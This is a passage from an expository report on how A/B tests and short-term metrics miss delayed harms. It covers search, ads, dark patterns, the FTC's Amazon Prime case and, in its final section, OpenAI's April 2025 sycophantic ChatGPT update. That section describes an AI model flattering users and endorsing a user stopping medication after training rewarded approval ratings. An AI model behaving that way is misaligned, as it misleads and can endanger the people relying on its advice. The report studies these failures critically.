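The absence of harmful launches is better evidence, but by the same arithmetic it rests on only about 86 launches. By the rule of three, the true rate of harmful launches could be as high as 3.5%, and perhaps higher, because arms of the same test tend to resemble each other. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 tests a year. If one test in ten leads to a launch, a rate of 3.5% would mean 35 harmful launches a year.

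The comparison also makes reversals hard to find, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. If a version added a minute of viewing a day for those 14 days, it would have to reduce viewing by more than 17 seconds a day over the next seven weeks before the average turned negative.

Other companies report results similar to Netflix's. Sigerson and colleagues cite a finding from Google that early effects usually have the same direction as late ones. They also quote a Microsoft team that in 2012 "could not find a single experiment" in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. *The Imperfections of A/B Testing* (Kohavi, 2024) is a general defence of A/B tests by the first author of that Microsoft paper. Kohavi recalls rerunning many tests of features whose gains seemed certain to fade, and finding the concern "overblown" most of the time. Gains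 do sometimes shrink a good deal. When Pinterest tested badges, the counters on an app's icon, daily users rose by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run.

### The exceptions

Facebook normally ranks a post lower if it looks like clickbait or links to a page crammed with advertisements. The company removed some of these filters for one random group of users. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) that this group was more active by most measures after a month and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but was less active after two years. The one-month result comes from a leaked internal document and the two-year result from a book. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how much less active the group was after two years.

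YouTube made the opposite kind of change when it lowered the rank of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. Facebook saw a similar pattern when it sent people only relevant notifications, according to Sigerson and colleagues. People spent less time on the app at first, but after a year they spent more time on it than the control group. An agent that discards whatever loses a two-week test would have discarded both changes, even though they were good for the company, and nobody would have learned about the later gains.

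The most detailed account of a reversal comes from an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, followed 2.2 million users for 47 days. About half of them got results from an older, weaker ranking algorithm. On the first day, these users typed 3.66 different queries per session, against 3.57 in the control group, because they had to rephrase their searches. The number of sessions per user also rose for three days. It then fell, but the drop took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. A manager who counted searches and stopped the test on the third day would have concluded that the worse engine was better.

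Song and colleagues also looked separately at people who had seen an especially bad set of results. Their sessions fell by 5% within days and by as much as 20% later. The share of their searches made only to reach a known site, such as typing "facebook" to get to Facebook, rose from about 40% to as much as 64%. Apparently they no longer trusted Bing with harder questions.

Yet the share of successful searches fell as soon as the ranking got worse. Song and colleagues counted a search as successful if the user clicked on a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds. With this metric, they didn't need a longer test to detect the damage.

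A confusing design can also look like a success. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's news page, msn.com, that replaced a button leading to Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks rose by 28% on the button, 27% on the button next to it, and 4.7% on the whole page. The extra clicks on the button then dwindled day by day. The researchers concluded that people had been clicking on it repeatedly, and trying the button next to it, because it no longer did what they expected. Microsoft stopped the test midway to avoid annoying more users.

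In all these cases, the early metric counted activity, but the change affected how much people got out of it. Clickbait, poor search results and a confusing button all increase clicks while making each click less useful. People take weeks or months to notice and change their habits. Sigerson and colleagues list three areas where reversals are more common: changes to content quality and relevance, games that push players too hard to spend money, and certain pricing tests. The shop's hidden delivery charge is more like these than like an ordinary improvement to a recommendation algorithm.

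For that reason, the low overall rate of reversals may be a poor guide to what an agent would produce. The rate comes from changes that people designed, most of which gave no reason to expect a reversal. An agent that keeps whatever raises clicks will favour clickbait whenever clickbait works. An internal Facebook analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that the problem is worst among the highest scorers. Users were more likely than average to call a post "bad for the world" if it was among the 1% or 2% with the widest reach. This is only indirect evidence about agents, since it concerns posts rather than changes to a product.

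### Advertising: when the size changes

Some of the longest experiments test advertising, and they show how slowly people react. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which the music service Pandora varied the number of ads for almost 35 million listeners over 21 months. Pandora interrupted the music three, four or six times an hour, with one ad per break, two ads per break, or alternating between one and two, making nine combinations. The group with the heaviest load heard 84% more ads per hour than the group with the lightest.

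In the first month, a 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02%. By the end, the reduction was 0.07%, and it levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. A one-month test would have found the right direction but underestimated the loss by a factor of three. How long a company has to wait also depends on what it measures. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment in which the effect on listening took more than a year to settle, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

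Pandora's early gain did not become a loss, at least in the number of ads heard, though the case is sometimes used as a cautionary tale about short tests. The group with the heaviest ad load heard 38% more ads per hour than the control group and listened for about 3% fewer hours in the final month, so it still heard roughly a third more ads in total. More of its members may also have paid for the ad-free version, since heavier advertising led more people to buy it. Pandora let the researchers publish their results on condition that they did not discuss what the company should do about them.

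Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied "ads blindness", the tendency of people who have seen poor ads to stop clicking on any ads. Short tests may suggest that more ads bring in more money, but longer tests at Google showed an effect large enough that the company cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited. Their conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, attributes the blindness to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on, and of the pages those ads led to.

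### Forecasting late effects from early data

Most companies can't wait a year for each decision, so they estimate the long-term effect from early data. The simplest estimate, which researchers call an *autosurrogate*, is the early effect on the same metric, multiplied by a correction factor if necessary. For example, a shop that cares about orders over a year would use orders in the first fortnight. Zhang and colleagues used a more refined version. In one variant, they used 63 days of pre-test data on the same subscribers to calculate how much weight each of the first 14 days should have in predicting the 63-day average, then applied those weights to the test.

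Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that autosurrogates are hard to beat. They also allow shorter tests. Netflix used the forecasts to identify 65% of the versions worth launching, so it would need to run about 53% more tests, at two weeks each, to gain as much as it did from two-month tests. The shorter length would make room for up to 300% more. This assumes that the new ideas are as good as the old ones and that their gains add up. Autosurrogates do worse with rare purchases such as travel, with new products, and where a company earns more now by giving people less reason to return.

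A *surrogate index* combines one or more early measurements into a forecast of the late outcome. A company can learn the index from ordinary records. Suppose the shop's records show that visitors who buy something in a given fortnight place one more order over the following year, on average, while visitors who buy nothing place 0.2. The index then forecasts

4,300 × 1 + 95,700 × 0.2 = 23,440 later orders from the new page, and

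4,000 × 1 + 96,000 × 0.2 = 23,200 from the old one,

a gain of 240. The forecast is valid only if the page affects later orders solely through early purchases, and if making someone buy now really does make them buy later. If either condition fails, the forecast can have the wrong sign, as in the surrogate paradox.

Goli and colleagues checked how badly ordinary records mislead by applying several standard statistical methods to Pandora's data without using the random assignment, then comparing the results with the experiment's. The results were often biased and sometimes had the wrong direction. For example, they suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, when more ads increased them. Even so, experts from two organisations told Sigerson and colleagues that effects on their indices had closely tracked the real long-term effects. But they had few long tests to check against,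 and an index's confidence interval is often too narrow because it leaves out the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

A company with enough long experiments can learn the index from past tests that measured both early and late effects, by working out which early effects best predicted the late ones. Customers who would have come back anyway bias estimates from ordinary records, but assigning users to arms at random removes that bias. However, if one arm happens to get keener users, its early and late numbers will both be high, and the two will seem connected even if the new version did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues point out that reshuffling users at random, so that no arm has any real effect, still produces a strong apparent relationship. One remedy is to split each experiment's users into two halves and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other.

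According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), Netflix compared a new metric of this kind with its old one on 123 past tests, adopted it, and later computed it for 257 tests. Google had far fewer data points, since each one was a study that typically lasted about three months. Hohnhold and colleagues could predict how people would react to many changes in the advertising system, but their model did not cover changes to the user interface, which they found "much harder to understand". A company that wants to forecast the late effects of a redesign may therefore have little evidence to use.

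The experts generally agreed that an index works only for the kind of change it was learned from. One learned from tests of notifications could be badly wrong about a ranking algorithm, and it may become outdated as the company starts testing other things. Their extreme example was the team that notified everyone on day seven to raise seven-day activity. A person had to think of that trick, but an agent with the index as its goal could try hundreds of changes and keep all that raised it, including any that worked in ways the past experiments had never covered.

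### Holdouts and what they cost

The only way to check a forecast is to run a holdout for at least some changes. It is hard to separate what people have learned from the immediate effect of the version they are seeing, which may itself vary with the season. Hohnhold and colleagues solved this by showing both groups the same version after the test. If the shop showed everyone the old page again and the people who had met the hidden charge still bought less, their experience of the charge would be the reason.

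That answer is available only after the test ends. To track the change during the test, Google added another group that also saw the new version, but picked new members for it every day. Each day, both groups saw the same thing, but only the long-running group was used to it. The difference between the groups showed how much people had learned so far.

Holdouts need many users. Suppose the shop followed its 100,000 visitors per arm for a year, and that repeat orders came at random and averaged one per buyer on the old page. By the usual rule of thumb, the shop could reliably detect a fall of about 7% in total orders. Because the new page starts with 300 extra buyers, total orders would fall that far only if repeat orders per buyer dropped by about a quarter. But the page becomes a net loss once they drop by 14%, so the shop could easily miss the harm from a drop between 14% and about a quarter.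 It would also lose track of visitors who cleared their cookies.

A holdout denies some people an improvement or exposes them to a harm. Meta, which owns Facebook, says in *Integrity holdouts* that it exempts a small subset of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement to measure what enforcement achieves. Also, when a company keeps changing the product, a holdout measures the combined effect of all the changes. If a company's agent releases dozens of changes a month, this would be a useful check on the agent as a whole, but it would not identify which change caused the damage.

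### The case for testing anyway

Kohavi wrote his defence of A/B testing in reply to a video by Solomon Kahn that listed 18 faults in it. He accepts some of them, including the danger of favouring short-term metrics, but argues that the alternatives are worse. Any quantitative method requires someone to choose a metric, and without one, companies tend to follow the opinion of the highest-paid person. In medicine, American rules of 1938 relied on doctors to judge which drugs suited their patients, but by 1970 regulators had decided that doctors could not tell effective drugs from useless ones.

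He adds that most useful effects are too small for anyone to notice without a test. Among 1,450 experiments at Bing, the largest improvement in the rate of successful searches was 0.28%. Tests also catch faults that quality checks miss. Microsoft releases hundreds of new Office features each month, all of which have passed those checks. When one makes the software crash more often, the A/B test reveals it, and engineers can switch it off.

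These are good arguments, although Kohavi teaches a course on A/B testing and co-wrote a book about it. They are strongest against replacing tests with opinion, which few critics of short tests would want to do. He also calculates that in a test with enough users, the chance of mistaking a loss for a gain is less than one in 800,000, but this covers only bad luck during the test, not effects that change afterwards. In response to the complaint that companies look at a single metric when they should look at several, he says that a driver should not blame the car for a badly chosen destination. The method may not be at fault, but the people who give the agent its goal still have to choose the right metrics.

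### What the long experiments leave out

Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce. Companies run few long experiments and do not choose them at random. Teams usually stop a test early if the effect is very large in either direction, and they reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. Obviously bad versions disappear first, so there is more evidence about changes that looked good. Frequent users are overrepresented, and people who stay away during the test are missing. Two months is also short compared with the exceptions. It might have been long enough to show YouTube's reversal, but Pandora's listeners were still adjusting after a year.

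The more serious gap is that the experiments nearly always measured use or revenue. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* is an exception, using a Facebook holdout group for a nine-year experiment on whether advertising leaves consumers better or worse off. The rarity of reversals is very weak evidence about security, because a shop can see years of higher orders before its first breach.

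Brand is easier for these companies to measure, because they can ask people what they think, but their attempts have had little success. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom measurably affect people's satisfaction with a platform or their attitude to the company. Facebook asked users whether it "cares about you", and even large product changes tested on large samples generally made no significant difference to their answers. Narrower questions work better. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of unfavourable comparisons with other people fell by 2%, while general well-being did not change.

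Cunningham and colleagues caution against concluding that platforms have no effect on such attitudes. Even large changes to ranking typically moved these attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks. By the rule of thumb used for the shop, detecting a shift of 0.05 takes 6,400 survey answers per arm, and detecting 0.01 takes 160,000. If opinion of the company falls equally in both arms, even that many answers will show no difference.

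## Brand damage in surveys, sales records and legal cases

A company's *brand* is what people remember about it and expect from it, including people who have never visited its website. A shop has a good brand if strangers have heard of it, expect the goods to arrive and would type in a card number without much thought. Brand damage means that people come to expect worse of the company. It costs the shop money when people buy less, wait for a discount or need more advertising before they visit.

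A/B tests are a poor way to detect brand damage, because bad press reaches both groups of visitors and the people it keeps away are in neither. Visitors have usually formed their opinion of a company over years, from deliveries, advertisements and friends, and using one version of a checkout page for two weeks changes it very little. That may be why even large product changes rarely had a measurable effect on what Facebook's users thought of the company.

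### Three ways to measure a brand

The most direct way to measure brand damage is a tracking survey. Every month, a company asks a fresh sample of the public the same questions, such as which online shops come to mind and whether they would trust the company's own shop with their card details. The method's great advantage is that the sample includes people who never visit the shop. If 40% of 1,000 people say they trust the shop, then by the usual rule of thumb a comparison of two months will reliably detect only a change of about 6 percentage points or more. Comparing a whole year of answers with the year before lowers that to 1.8 points, but the shop must then wait a year after making a change to get the result. Even a clear fall in trust does not identify the cause, which could be a rival's campaign, a price rise or a breach at another shop.

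A company can test whether an advertisement causes a change in opinion by showing it to one random group, withholding it from another, and asking both groups the same questions a few days later. The shop could do this with its checkout page by e-mailing a question to visitors in both arms of the test. If 2% of them replied, it would have 2,000 answers per arm, enough to detect a gap of about 4 percentage points in the share who trust the shop, but few single pages have an effect that large. The people who reply may also be unusual, and if the new page changes who replies, the two groups of answers are no longer comparable. A survey sent within days will miss any resentment about a charge that customers haven't noticed yet.

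Both methods record what people say, which may differ from what they do. Customers may say they trust a shop less but keep buying from it out of habit, or have no complaint and still leave.

Sales models use purchases instead. An analyst separates the short bumps in sales that follow a discount or a campaign from the base, meaning the sales a brand would make anyway, and then estimates whether the base, or buyers' sensitivity to price, drifts after the company changes its marketing. *The Long-Term Effect of Marketing Strategy on Brand Sales* (Ataman, Mela and Van Heerde, 2010) uses such models, which let the base shift from one period to the next. The main weakness is that companies don't assign their marketing at random. Managers often cut prices because sales are weak, so a fall in sales can just as easily be the cause of a promotion as its result. The method also needs years of data, and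 an agent that changes a product every few days would leave very little data on each version.

### What frequent discounts do to later buying

A discount easily wins a short test because people buy more when the price is lower. In *The Long-Term Impact of Promotion and Advertising on Consumer Brand Choice*, Mela, Gupta and Lehmann (1997) studied what happens when a whole market gets used to discounts, using 8¼ years of purchase records from a consumer panel for one frequently bought packaged good. They tested whether buyers' responses to prices and promotions changed over the years, and whether those changes followed shifts in advertising and promotion. Buyers became more sensitive to both price and promotions, and the results fit the explanation that less advertising and more discounting caused the change.

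People who once paid full price now wait for a sale, which is brand damage in a fairly literal sense. But the evidence comes from a single product category, and advertising fell while promotions rose, so it is hard to be sure how much each contributed.

Jedidi, Mela and Gupta (1999), in *Managing Advertising and Promotion for Long-Run Profitability*, estimated the size of the effect, again with more than eight years of panel data and a model that allowed for competitors' reactions. The long-term effect of promotions on sales was negative and about two-fifths as large as the short-term gain. Promotions therefore still increased the number of units sold, but by less than a short test would suggest.

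A discount can increase total sales without increasing profit. Suppose the shop normally sells 5,000 units of a product in a fortnight, at $10 profit each. It takes $1 off the price and sells 6,000, so profit rises from $50,000 to $54,000 and the discount wins the test. If the shop later loses full-price sales equal to two-fifths of the 1,000 extra units, it loses 400 × $10 = $4,000, which cancels the gain.

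Other researchers found much less lasting harm. In *The Long-Term Effects of Price Promotions on Category Incidence, Brand Choice and Purchase Quantity*, Pauwels, Hanssens and Siddarth (2002) analysed weekly sales of one perishable and one storable product. They found virtually no permanent effects of price promotions on whether people bought in the category, which brand they chose or how much they bought.

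The two findings may not conflict, because the studies asked different questions. Pauwels and colleagues asked whether a promotion has a permanent effect after sales settle down, while Mela and colleagues asked how years of increasingly frequent promotion affect buyers. One discount may do no lasting harm even if frequent discounting does. This is a problem for a company that lets an agent test offers every week, because each test measures one discount, while the winning offers together amount to a policy that no test has compared with an alternative.

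### Manipulative sign-up screens and the anger they cause

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) used representative samples of American consumers to test designs that pressure or confuse people into buying. In the first experiment, they offered participants a dubious data-protection service. One group saw a plain choice between accepting and declining, a second saw a mildly manipulative version, and a third saw an aggressive version with more obstacles to declining.

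| Version of the offer | Share who signed up | Backlash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% | (comparison group) |
| Mildly manipulative | 25.8% | No clear backlash |
| Aggressively manipulative | 41.9% | Strong |

If sign-ups were the only metric, the aggressive version would win easily. A company that also tracked anger as a guardrail metric would reject it and release the mild version, which more than doubled sign-ups without visibly upsetting anyone. With manipulative designs, the price of the service made almost no difference to how many people signed up. This strongly suggests that many of those who accepted had not weighed the service against its price.

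Luguri and Strahilevitz found no backlash against the mild version, but they measured people's mood straight after the offer, and nobody in the experiment later found an unexpected charge on a bank statement. Their result shows that people often fail to notice mild manipulation while it is happening. It is little evidence of how they feel about the company three months later, when they find out. Less educated participants were also more susceptible to the mild version, so an average over all customers can hide that the extra sign-ups come disproportionately from less educated people.

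### Customers after a data breach

A data breach is a harsher test of a brand because the company usually has to tell its customers. In *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior*, Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018) studied a multichannel retailer that announced the theft of some customers' data. They compared how spending changed after the announcement among the affected customers and the rest, a *difference-in-differences* design that removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the season. The affected customers cut their spending significantly, but some moved to parts of the business that the breach had not touched. A retailer's other channels can absorb some of the damage, according to a summary from Illinois State University.

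The same subtraction can also leave some of the brand damage out of the estimate. The unaffected customers heard the announcement too. If it made them trust the retailer less and spend less, the subtraction removed that drop along with the seasonal change, and the true loss was larger than the estimate.

Later studies found that customers soon return to their old habits. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* examines several breaches in India. After one at a food-delivery platform, digital payments fell by 9% relative to cash, but the gap was gone three months later. Few customers left, and breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects. Molitor's *Customer responses and economic consequences of data breach announcements* examines a hospitality company that lost more than 380 million customer records. Its revenue dipped for about two months and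 then recovered.

Such a dip would cost the example shop very little. At a conversion rate of 4.3%, its 5.2 million yearly visitors bring in about $2.2 million in profit. If a breach cut sales by 9% and the effect faded steadily to nothing over three months, the shop would lose about 1.1% of a year's profit, or $25,000. The example assumed that a breach would cost the shop $10 million in total, so nearly all of that would have to come from fraud, repairs, lawsuits and fines.

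These figures may be too optimistic for a small shop. A food-delivery platform or a large hotel company has regular customers, while a little-known shop might lose its customers for good. The studies also measure only purchases, so customers may trust the company less but still buy because it is convenient. Even so, the findings weaken the idea that fear for the brand will make a company careful about security. If customers come back within a quarter, a manager who cares only about sales has little reason to spend much on preventing the next breach.

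### Amazon Prime

The best-documented case of a company choosing between sign-ups and trust is Amazon Prime, a subscription for fast delivery, video and other services that cost Americans $14.99 a month or $139 a year in 2023. In June 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces consumer-protection law, sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people without their consent. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) gives only the agency's side, and Amazon later settled without admitting the allegations, but the complaint quotes heavily from Amazon's own documents.

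According to the complaint, shoppers at checkout reached a page they could not skip. It had a large orange button, which in 2018 read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a 30-day free trial of Prime that then became a paid subscription, even if the shopper abandoned the order. To decline, shoppers had to click a less conspicuous blue link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The monthly price and the automatic renewal were in small print at the bottom.

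Customers could join Amazon Prime in one or two clicks, but cancelling took at least six clicks across four pages with fifteen options in total, or eight pages on a phone. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The "End Membership" button only led to more pages, which showed customers what they would lose, offered cheaper plans and repeatedly invited them to stay. The process ran from 2016 until about April 2023, and the FTC alleges that Amazon judged its success by the number of cancellations it prevented.

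Amazon knew from its own survey that people were joining Prime by mistake. In the winter of 2018–19, some customers who cancelled gave the reason "I did not mean to sign up for Amazon Prime". In September 2020, the company estimated how many subscribers did not know they had subscribed. That estimate and the survey figure are blacked out in the public version of the complaint.

Amazon also knew that clearer sign-up screens reduced Prime subscriptions. In 2018, a team tested some on a small share of US customers. The new button read "Start your 30-day FREE trial", the link to decline read "No Thanks", and the price appeared outside the small print. Subscriptions fell, and the Prime division dropped the project. In June 2019, senior vice-president Russell Grandinetti told the division to improve the page only "while not hurting signups". In September 2020, the division released clearer screens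 across the United States. Subscriptions fell again, Prime was on course to miss its financial goals, and executives reversed the changes that December. A 2021 memo advised against such abrupt changes because of "the shock to business performance".

The FTC counts four attempts to make the screens clearer from 2018 to 2021, and alleges that Amazon's leaders had the changes undone each time. In its detailed account, the FTC describes customers seeing clearer screens in two of those attempts, the 2018 test and the 2020 release. Amazon agreed to change course in May 2021, less than two months after the FTC demanded information from it. European regulators were also pressing the company.

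Nothing suggests that Amazon's tests were statistically unsound. They measured sign-ups, which fell when the page was made clearer. The problem was the choice of baseline and metric. Suppose a confusing page signs up 1,000 people, 200 of whom did not intend to join. A clear page that signs up all 800 of the others will look like a 20% loss. An internal memo in 2020 made much the same point. Staff had been judging each clearer version by its effect on sign-ups and paid members, compared with the confusing page. The memo called this approach "short sighted" and proposed considering "the impact on member trust and brand equity" instead.

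Amazon had the data for a better metric. It knew how many people started to cancel Prime, failed to, and then used no Prime services in the next thirty days. A team that counted only members who used the service would have seen a much smaller loss from the clearer page. But Amazon judged the Prime division largely by its number of subscribers. It judged the design group that wanted the changes partly by how many customer frustrations the group removed, and that group had no authority over the page.

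This was only partly a failure of testing. Designers and researchers saw the harm, described it in writing and proposed remedies, but executives overruled them because they had a target to meet. Expert review of a page will not protect a brand if the person who makes the final decision is judged on the metric the test measures. An agent told to increase subscribers would at least start with the same incentive, and it would have no colleagues writing memos to object.

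The case ended on 25 September 2025, two days after the trial opened. The FTC announced that Amazon would pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people. Amazon must also provide a clear button for declining Prime, state the price and renewal terms during sign-up, and let people cancel the same way they joined. The company maintained that it had always worked "incredibly hard to make it clear and simple" to join or leave, Axios reported in *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025).

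### Manipulation that leaves no measurable damage

A manager could read this as a reason to keep the confusing page. Amazon takes in $2.5 billion in sales about every 33 hours, and its shares hardly moved on the news, according to Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members*. By the FTC's figures, subscription fees brought in $25 billion a year, so the settlement equaled a tenth of one year's fees. It came to about $71 for each affected customer, or less than five months of membership. The mild designs that Luguri and Strahilevitz tested caused no backlash, and even a data breach seems to weaken a large company's business only somewhat, for two or three months.

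Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Investors had known about the lawsuit for more than two years, so a steady share price on the day of the settlement shows mainly that the sum did not surprise them. The share price reflects expected profit and is almost no evidence of whether people trust Amazon. Nobody can compare Amazon with an otherwise identical company that let its customers leave in one click. Amazon may also be a poor guide for small shops, whose customers can easily go elsewhere if they are annoyed. And if a tracking survey can reliably detect only falls of 6 points or more, a company could lose 3 points of trust and honestly report finding no damage.

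Still, the manager is probably right about some designs. A customer who never notices a charge has no reason to think worse of the company, but still loses the money. One Amazon employee wrote to a vice-president in 2020 that an unknown $12.99 charge "could mean grocery money for a family". Better brand measurement would not detect such a design, because the brand is undamaged. If a company does not want this income, somebody has to forbid the design before the agent starts testing and accept the lower sign-up rate.

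## A case report: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

Amazon's designers could explain exactly what was wrong with the Prime sign-up page. In April 2025, testers at OpenAI had a vaguer complaint about a ChatGPT update that had just done well in an A/B test. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The update had made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right.

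OpenAI gave its main explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Six months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on how clear the testers' warning was.

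### Four checks before release

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default AI model at the time. OpenAI trains its models first on examples of good answers and then by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might reflect whether an answer is correct and another whether it is safe, and OpenAI chooses how much weight each gets. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers.

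OpenAI then put the model through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of tasks, including maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide, health and similar subjects | Among the best of many candidates |
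| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model at length and judge how it behaves | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many versions of the update, and only the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety reached the A/B test. A version that staff called HH won. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

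Some testers disliked HH, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well to it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, and complaints started at once. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, lists reports of ChatGPT praising a plan to sell "shit on a stick" and endorsing a user's decision to stop taking medication. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

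### How approval rose while the answers got worse

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about a bad business plan, and the model can write an honest answer or a flattering one. The main reward signal scores the honest answer 3 points higher. Engineers then make three changes to the training, each of which happens to favour the flattering answer by 1.2 points. With any one change, the honest answer still leads by 1.8 points. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6 points and training pushes the model towards flattery, which an engineer who tested the changes separately would not expect.

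The numbers are invented, but they follow OpenAI's explanation. The company had changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries blamed user feedback more directly, reporting that staff found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

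The A/B test could not correct this mistake because it counted thumbs-ups, and training had already rewarded answers that earned them. A thumbs-up for deserved praise looks the same in the data as one for empty praise. Users often can't tell the two kinds of praise apart either, because someone who is told that their plan is brilliant doesn't see ChatGPT say the same about a worse one. Usage was no better a metric, since people may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because it flatters them.

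The test may even have correctly measured what most users preferred, but OpenAI was wrong to treat that preference as proof of quality. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a thousand hated the update, that would be 500,000 people, enough to cause an outcry but too few to move an average much.

In that first post, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. But a longer test might not have helped. People eventually used Microsoft's degraded search engine less, which revealed the problem, but they might keep coming back to a flattering chatbot. In a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't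 prove that ChatGPT harmed them, since troubled people may use it more, but it makes rising usage a poor sign that people are better off.

OpenAI had enough users to measure serious harm directly. After August 2025, it estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a one-fifth increase in that rate would take about 570,000 users per arm by the usual rule of thumb, or roughly a thousandth of ChatGPT's weekly users in April. But it would also have required analysing conversations for such signs, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report the company was not yet doing.

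### What the testers noticed

OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the sycophancy.

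Both accounts could be true if the discussion never made it into the formal test results, but neither is impartial. OpenAI wrote while memories were fresh, but the company looks better if nobody named the problem before the release. The employees spoke months later, when the problem was well known, and may remember their warning as clearer than it was.

If the testers reported only a feeling, the expert method also fell short, because it gave the company little to act on. A tester could turn such a feeling into a number in an afternoon by writing 50 bad business plans, submitting each to the old and new models, and counting how often each model praised them. If the old model praised 10 and the new one 25, the difference would be about 3.3 standard errors.

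OpenAI had good reason to test for sycophancy. Its published rules for its models prohibited it, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its rival Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was developing its own, but its release process in April 2025 did not include one.

Flattery is easier to test for than damage to a brand, once somebody has thought of it. The blogger Simon Willison, in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, quotes a 2026 report in which Anthropic used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy in conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A classifier like this makes mistakes, but OpenAI could have used one as a guardrail metric in its A/B test. It could also have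 shown OpenAI which subjects to check, since the overall figure of 9% doesn't reveal the much higher rates on two subjects where people may be especially vulnerable.

### Who could stop the release

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mainly covered harm by malicious users. The company used its newer evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop launches. Testers could give their opinion but couldn't veto a release, and when their opinion conflicted with the A/B test results, OpenAI followed the results.

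Willison considered this the biggest mistake, and the evidence mostly supports him. A sycophancy evaluation would probably have caught the problem, and a more precise report from the testers would have been harder to dismiss. Even without either, OpenAI knew before the release that experienced staff disliked the model's behaviour, and it could have delayed the update for a few days to find out why.

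Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who had authorised the release. OpenAI has written only that "we" decided. It would help to know whether the people who decided were judged on usage, as Amazon's Prime division was judged on subscriptions. By April, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. An agent told to release whichever version won the A/B test would also have released HH, without having to overrule anyone.

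### What OpenAI changed

In its May account, OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, and to act on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try models early.

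Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has kept its commitment to block launches, because companies seldom announce models they decide not to release. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to check them.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. These results suggest OpenAI can reduce sycophancy when it tries, but they don't show whether a tester can now stop a release.

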